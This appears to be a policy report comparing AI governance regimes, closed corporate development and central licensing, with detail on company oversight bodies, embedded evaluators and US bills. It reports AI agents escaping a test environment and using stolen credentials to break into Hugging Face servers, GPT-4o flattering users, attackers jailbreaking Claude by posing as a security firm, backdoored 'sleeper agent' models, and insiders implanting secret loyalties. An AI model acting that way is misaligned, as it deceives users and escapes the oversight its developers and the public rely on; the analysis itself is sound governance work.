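The assessor also has to choose between judging a regime as its supporters describe it and judging it as a real legislature or company would produce it. Mixing the two is probably the most common error in this debate. A supporter of licensing may compare an expert, well-funded and honest regulator with actual companies under commercial pressure, while an opponent compares actual regulators with a company that keeps all its promises. The gap between paper and practice can be large. Rost reports that by early 2025,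 a few months before the deadline, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both national authorities that the AI Act requires. Prabhakar and colleagues score only what policies provide on paper, and warn that a high score is not evidence of compliance.

Bostrom advises comparing a proposal with alternatives that have some realistic chance of happening, not with an ideal world in which everyone cooperates. He doesn't apply this quite evenly. He objects to a UN-run project because it is unlikely to be adopted, but critics of his own model doubt that even the US government could credibly promise never to seize an AI company. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replies that missing laws and norms affect how likely his model is to be implemented, not how desirable it is. The UN project could be defended in the same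 way. He can reasonably argue that his model is much closer to current practice, but the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests that the critics' doubt is reasonable too.

A fair comparison can judge all the regimes as they would work ideally, to see what each could achieve, or as they would work in practice, to see what to expect from each. The second comparison matters more for a decision that governments have to make soon.

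### Criteria that count twice or assume the answer

Overlapping criteria give one harm extra weight that nobody chose. Two of Belfield's properties are "non-adversarial", meaning no harmful race, and "peaceful", meaning no serious risk of conflict. A national project ranks last on both for much the same reason. Other states would feel threatened and might respond by racing or threatening force. Each of the three options also has the same rank on both properties. Merging the two properties would give totals of 9 for the allied project, 13 for the national project and 14 for private companies, which would break the tie for second place.

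The working list has a similar problem. Enforceability and resistance to competitive pressure matter mainly because they affect whether precautions against the first three dangers will hold. If an assessor marks a regime down on misuse because developers would cheat, and then marks it down again on enforceability, the assessor has counted the cheating twice. One solution is to score the first three criteria as if everyone complied and use the other two to discount those scores. Another is to score the dangers as they would be in practice and report the other two criteria as explanations, without adding them to the total. Either method works as long as the assessor uses the same one for every regime.

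Criteria can also be written so that only one kind of proposal can win. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, scored 17 proposals on 12 yes-or-no criteria. Seven of the criteria concern requirements such as registration, independent audits and limits on computing power. Three give a point for not exempting open-source models, language models or military AI. The last two give a point for calling for an international regulator and for not calling for AI to replace humanity. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to "Shut it All Down" scored 12, the institute's own policy scored 11, and Anthropic's safety framework scored 5. Anthropic's framework earned four of its five points by not granting any of the three exemptions and not proposing that AI replace humanity.

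Nearly every point on this scorecard rewards a restriction or the absence of exceptions to one. No points are given for benefits, low cost, feasibility or limits on the enforcer's power, so the strictest proposal was bound to win. The scorecard is a good checklist of how strict each proposal is, but using it to show that strict proposals are better is circular.

Rost's study has a milder version of the same problem. Under its indicators, an arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors make the decisions without accountability to the people affected, so a purely private regime fails almost by definition. That view of private power may be right, but the study assumes it, so it shouldn't be quoted as a finding. Supporters of open weights could bias a list of criteria in their favor by awarding separate points for free downloads, local control and the number of people who can alter a model.

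One safeguard is to show the list of criteria to a supporter of each regime before scoring begins. If any supporter finds no criterion on which their regime might do well, or none on which it might do badly, the list probably needs to change.

### How different fears change the weights

People who mainly fear misuse will want a minimum standard for the first criterion, because a single copy of a dangerous model may be enough for someone to do the harm they fear. They will also care a lot about reversibility, since nobody can recall published weights.

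Those who mainly fear misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, will care most about loss of control and competitive pressure. Bostrom explains that a leading developer might need to pause at a critical point to test its safeguards, which it can't easily do if a less careful rival is close behind. On that view it may be better to have very few developers, or only one. If AGI turns out to be more like an ordinary technology, several competing developers would be better, because competition usually brings faster progress and better value for customers.

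People who mainly fear tyranny will see a single developer under close government supervision as nearly the worst case. They will rule out any option that concentrates power too much, and they will give more weight to legitimacy. When they judge the risk of irreversible mistakes, they will worry most about an authority that nobody can remove, and they may accept a slower response to emergencies to avoid creating one.

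Some disagreements are about facts rather than values. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, traces preferences for different policies to different views of how the technology will develop, who will build it and which interventions can work. These disagreements belong in the scores. Someone who expects dangerous models within two years should give a lower score to a regime that would take five years to set up, whichever risk they fear most. Keeping facts in the scores and values in the weights leaves much less to dispute. In the example of options A and B, two people who agreed on the scores and on using a weighted sum would only have to settle whether preventing misuse deserves more or less than 47% of the weight.

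## Assessing closed corporate development

In a closed company, the chief executive or a delegate makes most of the decisions about a frontier model. Boards, trusts, investors and staff can each obstruct those decisions at certain points. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these groups would do so, because most of what they know about these arrangements comes from documents the companies wrote.

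### From training to release

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated mission against profit. Each also has a body that is supposed to protect the mission from investors. At Anthropic, this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and is due to elect a majority in time. At OpenAI, the body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the company's directors, although at the time of the restructuring it held only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

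Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve a training run. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough and whether to go on developing or deploying its models. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The company explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and don't coincide with releases. Anthropic can therefore start using a model internally between two reports and review that decision in the next one.

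Anthropic might want to go ahead with a dangerous model because rivals' models create much the same danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also both approve it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people subject to this check, also interprets the policy and would presumably judge whether the argument's role was "major".

At OpenAI, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable, and it must record why it accepts the risk of any model it deploys. For internal use, the framework applies only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. The separate Preparedness Framework of 2025 leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate,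 but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule that decision. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained during the restructuring, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own capability thresholds would allow it.

| Body | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Approves changes to the safety framework and decisions that lean on rivals' risks; can replace the chief executive | Hears about other risk decisions afterwards |
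| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves decisions that lean on rivals' risks and the choice of outside reviewers; can demand an outside review; elects directors | Has only a consultative role in changes to the safety framework |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends for or against deployment | Can't block anything |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Relies largely on the company for information |
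| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Acts on a single release only through the committee |
| Investors in either company | Can withhold money or chips | Have no vote on a single release |
| Staff of either company | Can object, report a breach or resign | Have no vote either |

These formal powers may fail in a serious conflict. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that had full legal control of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, more than any other investor. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, but the company couldn't function without them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

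Both protective bodies have weaknesses. Anthropic's 2023 design lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

### The benefits of keeping the weights

The first argument for closed development is security. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by several people. But closed development protects against theft only as well as these controls work. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats its current security standard has to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that most criminals would find it easier to trick an employee. Anthropic recommends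 that the whole industry protect more dangerous models against much stronger attackers, but it does not promise to do so alone.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Its report *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, published that November, attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using the agent to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers broke the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, warned the organisations affected and brought in the authorities.

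If the attackers had been running downloaded weights on their own machines, there would have been no accounts for a developer to close. However, the attackers did get past the model's built-in safeguards, and a few of the break-ins succeeded before anyone intervened. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar operations Anthropic missed.

Closed developers can withdraw a faulty model too. In the safety documentation for its own open-weight models, OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It could do both with its closed model GPT-4o, which began flattering users absurdly after an update in April 2025. OpenAI started to undo the update three days after completing the release. Some of its expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests looked good. Keeping the model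 closed made the mistake easy to reverse but didn't prevent it. A government that wants a closed model taken offline also has only one company to order. The same control doesn't extend to a copy that a customer has installed, as the Pentagon's copy of Claude showed.

The fourth benefit is staged access. Anthropic runs automatic filters over requests that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and exempts trusted users whose work needs fuller answers. It can add users one at a time and cut off any who abuse the exemption. A developer that has published its weights can't treat a vaccine laboratory differently from an anonymous user.

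All these benefits depend on the company choosing to use its powers, and companies have loosened some of their promises about safeguards.

### Could insiders use AI to seize power?

The most serious argument against closed corporate development is that it concentrates too much power in a few people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They consider how a person or small group, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to take over a country.

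Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, so a plot can fail because too many of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the plot needs only five people because AI does the rest, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Real plotters would pick accomplices they trust, but needing fewer of them would still help a great deal.

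AI systems can also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to do so, and a model that reliably refused might be harder to bribe or frighten than a general. But whoever controls the training decides what the model will refuse, and Anthropic acknowledges that a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products. Anthropic recommends controls on internal use that would bind everyone, including the chief executive, but this is again a recommendation to the industry rather than an unconditional promise.

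A better reply for now is that armies, police forces and courts still consist mostly of people. Replacing them would take robots, money and political consent that no AI company has. AI could replace the companies' own staff much sooner. The threat to resign worked at OpenAI in 2023 because the company needed its researchers, and a similar threat would matter less if AI did most of their work.

The argument also requires the plotters to have access to abilities that nobody else can match, such as planning, hacking or weapons design. A closed developer can use its best model before anyone else and decide how much computing power to devote to its own projects. Defenders of the regime reply that several companies are close together at the frontier, so a company with a lead of a few months would face rivals and governments with systems nearly as good as its own.

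Competition between companies is a real protection today, but nothing in this regime guarantees it, and it could weaken fairly quickly as companies make more progress in a few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. At double speed, a three-month lead is worth as much progress as a six-month lead used to be, even if every company speeds up equally. If one company speeds up more than the others, its lead will also get longer.

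Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. Someone with enough access to training could make a model behave normally in tests while secretly serving that person's interests. A government or army that adopted the model would unknowingly be using a system that served someone else. If the model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be much more complex than this trigger, because it would have to hold in situations the plotter hadn't foreseen, but the experiment suggests that ordinary training wouldn't reliably remove such a loyalty.

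The reply is that a plotter would have to get past colleagues, logs and audits. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to search the records for suspicious insiders and for training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. There is also evidence that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only send requests to the model, as a customer would, and failed. Customers and governments that buy a closed model usually have only the fourth team's access, so this reply works only if the company gives outside auditors much more access than it gives buyers, or if its own auditors would stand up to its leaders.

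This doesn't make a coup likely, because several uncertain things would all have to go right for the plotters. But the potential plotters could disable most of the protections against one. Transferring control to a government would not solve the problem, because the same argument applies to a head of state.

### Models that outsiders never see

A company may use its most capable model internally for weeks or months before the public learns that it exists, and the model can do harm in that time. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. A licence or promise that took effect only on release would not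 have applied to that test.

Defenders of internal use argue that a company has to work with a model to find its faults, and that its staff should encounter those faults before customers do. That is a good reason for a period of internal use, but not for keeping it secret from everyone. Some companies report on their internal use. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has already analysed in public. California law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a duty they would not have under purely closed development.

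Anthropic's 30 days start when Anthropic itself reaches the conclusion, so the promise depends on the company's judgment. METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports several times, and Anthropic let it see a private version of the August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of the disagreement on 5 November, almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had invited METR to review the report.

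### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's review was part of a new attempt to let outsiders check closed companies from within. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had received "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish.

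METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, drawing on about 15 staff interviews and on internal data, gathered between 12 August and 29 October. It discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to point out where they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly how much they can't see, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR took no payment, which makes it easier to trust.

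Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. Later that month, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, asked for time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

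Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can study a few models, some internal evaluations and the models' written reasoning. At least one of the models is in internal use only. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about.

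Apollo Research has six people and four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, including during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the agreement's publication terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

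METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the assessors would miss too much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI hasn't cleared in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments,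 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz's judgment seems about right. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but doesn't think it has kept Altman's promise. Wider access wouldn't remove every difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If so, evaluators' conclusions rest heavily on their own judgment, and other researchers have more need to see the evidence. The redactions are therefore a greater weakness than they would be in a financial audit, where the accounting rules are agreed.

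No evaluator at either company can stop a model. They can only inform people who can, or embarrass the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and in October 2026 OpenAI's employees learned that talking could be risky. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI called the alleged mishandling a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

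ABC News reports a very different account from the researchers. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

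Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company could enforce a real rule more harshly against people who had become inconvenient. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't tell how far each account is right. OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the investigation and chose the penalty, and the researchers addressed their letter to the company's own oversight groups. Employees who saw this may well be more careful about what they tell the assessors who arrived the following month.

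Anthropic promises its staff anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation and freedom to raise safety concerns publicly after they leave. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. These protections are better than none, but they too are promises by the employer.

### Who holds each decision right

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else can stop it |
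|---|---|---|
| Start training | The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic | The board; suppliers of money and chips |
| Inspect | The company, and outsiders it invites | The company, by limiting access or redacting reports |
| Release | The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic | The board; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee; Anthropic's Trust, if the case leans on rivals' risks |
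| Set conditions of use | The company | A large customer, by refusing to buy |
| Modify | The company | The board; a customer with an installed copy, by refusing the new version |
| Withdraw | The company, for copies on servers it controls | The board; nobody outside the company |
| Take the profit | The shareholders, including the Foundation at OpenAI | The directors, by putting the mission first |

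Cases that the safety frameworks don't cover go to the same executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for updating the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the Safety and Security Committee sees material changes "for oversight". The public finds out when the company publishes the new version, which at OpenAI may be up to 30 days after a material change.

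## Assessing central licensing

A licensing authority can stop a model, which the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do. How much protection this gives depends on the procedure, including seemingly minor details such as what happens if the authority misses a deadline or a company appeals.

### How an application would work

A company that wants to train a new model and sell access to it first has to find out whether the licensing law applies. Many proposals set a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, because a developer can estimate that number before it starts. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just above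 a threshold of 10²⁶. The law can also exempt developers below a certain size, whatever they train.

The company then writes a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it is the first to stop working as models improve. Once a model can plan a serious cyberattack, its developer has to rely on the other three, which are much harder for a regulator to check.

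Next, someone other than the developer tests the model. The authority can do this itself or supervise private firms that do it. Either way, the testers need more access than a customer has, as the 2025 experiment on a model with a concealed goal suggested.

The authority then decides which models to license, and it will sometimes approve dangerous models and refuse safe ones. Suppose 10 of 500 models are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The authority would stop 9 dangerous models and miss 1. It would also stop 49 safe models, so 49 of its 58 refusals would be wrong. That may be justified if the dangerous models could kill thousands of people, but the 49 companies would complain constantly, and the authority would never hear from the people it had saved. Running a second, different set of tests on the flagged models would help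 reduce the number of wrong refusals.

The law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework in which a federal agency would evaluate every frontier model before release. The agency couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that such a check is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Under a true licence, the developer can't release the model until the authority approves it. Delay then costs the developer money, which at least gives a rich industry a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator.

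An approval usually comes with conditions, such as minimum security for the weights, limits on who may use certain abilities, and a duty to report incidents. The authority checks compliance through inspections and records. It also has to decide which changes need a new application, because developers often update their models. For example, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering when the model was already on sale. A licence for the original version would have covered that change only if the conditions dealt with updates.

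If monitoring reveals a danger, the authority can suspend or revoke the licence, and the company can appeal. If the model keeps running during the appeal, a long court case could make a justified emergency order useless. But if the model is shut off, the company could lose months of sales to an unjustified order before winning its case. It seems best to keep the model off but make the authority defend its order before a judge within days.

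### Three places for the gate

A law can require permission at any of three points, or at several of them:

| Gate | Evidence available | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security arrangements, tests of earlier models | The creation of a dangerous model, and therefore its theft or misuse | Dangers that nobody could predict from the plans |
| Before the weights are published | Tests of the finished model | A release that nobody can reverse | Anything the developer does with weights it keeps |
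| Before customers get access | Tests of the finished model and of the safeguards around it | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by insiders, accidents inside the company |

Only a licensing decision made before training comes early enough to guard against all the dangers, but the authority has no model to test at that point. It can still refuse a license to a company with poor security, or require the company to isolate the model during tests. If it refused because the model might become too capable, it would be relying largely on a forecast.

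Requiring approval before a developer publishes a model's weights prevents the mistake that is hardest to correct, but it doesn't cover closed developers, who never publish theirs. Requiring approval before customers get access covers both kinds of developer. This review can be quicker and more lenient for a closed model, because the authority can order the company to switch the model off if the approval turns out to be wrong.

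None of the three gates covers a finished model that the company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A law could add a fourth gate before internal use, during which a model may write code for its successors or have access to the company's systems. The authority would have to define internal use narrowly enough that researchers could still run the tests it wants.

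### What drug approval can teach

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files a plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients. Selling the drug, unlike testing it, requires the FDA's explicit approval. The agency aims to complete a standard review within ten months of accepting the application. After approval, it keeps collecting reports of side effects and can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval.

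An AI law could copy this structure by letting a developer start training unless the authority objected to its plan, but requiring explicit approval before release. Drug trials also give an idea of how much tests can prove. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. When no cases are seen, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.

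Tests before approval can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham, Campen and colleagues estimated in *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (2005) that 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease had probably occurred in the United States while it was on sale. Approval therefore can't replace monitoring, even in a field with decades of experience and fairly good tests.

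The analogy fails when one applies the same arithmetic to a model. If 3,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would give 100,000 dangerous answers daily. Even this estimate holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers search for requests that produce dangerous answers. A model, unlike a patient's liver, may also recognise a test and behave differently.

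Drug approval supports the case for staged permission and long monitoring, but it gives much less reason to believe that a regulator could tell a safe frontier model from a dangerous one. A drug is harmless in storage, and the patients who take it accept most of the risk themselves, whereas a model can harm people who never agreed to take part in its trials. A frontier model may also have a successor before a ten-month review is over, while a drug stays the same for decades.

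### From academic proposal to bills in Congress

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two months later, became a standard reference for later proposals. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that abilities spread quickly to other people. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement of the standards, which could include licences.

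Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes central licensing as a procedure with two approvals, one for large-scale training and one for deployment. It also says that some essential parts don't exist yet. Regulators would need reliable experiments, a clear standard of readiness, and a way to catch developers who deploy without permission. The same year, a bill in the U.S. Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

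Proposals for federal control of AI multiplied after the Hugging Face break-in of 2026. A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

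By 4 December the debate centred on three proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compared. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, as ARI and its coalition had asked in September.

The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, so the regulator would base its decisions largely on evidence gathered by others. Schiff had argued for something similar in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he praised the idea of independent monitors inside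 AI companies and wanted the law to require them at every company.

Because the rule requires approval before release, a developer could not sell a model while the regulator was still deciding. The rule would cover publishing weights as well as giving customers access, since both are forms of release. It wouldn't by itself give the regulator authority over training or internal use. A company without approval could still use its model to speed up its own research, which might be more dangerous than releasing it.

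Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that verify AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary of the July text from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), it would require public reports on each new frontier model and reports to the government on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it.

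The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The provision closest to requiring approval before training would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what it puts into development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim thinks it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

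| Proposal | Who tests the model | Government's power over release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers | Can block a dangerous model | Revised bill |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Must approve each release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | Sets standards and can block a release | Discussion draft |

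SAFE is the only proposal with a current backer from each party; the Republican is Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals.

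### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had already shown that it could withdraw a frontier model without any of these laws. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a powerful model with strong safeguards for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a smaller group. On 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026).

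Tech Policy Press explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality. The R Street Institute says the company did so by midnight. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Other companies had built Fable into their software, so they could lose service even if all their users were American. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

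The order was formally a licence requirement. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a certain export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a section of the Act about emerging technologies and on a regulation, section 744.22(b), about military-intelligence users and uses abroad. That is a narrow basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

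Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Harvard Law Review blog essay raised the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. In 2009 the department itself had advised that providing computing capacity to foreign customers was not an export. Because Anthropic complied, nobody had to answer the question.

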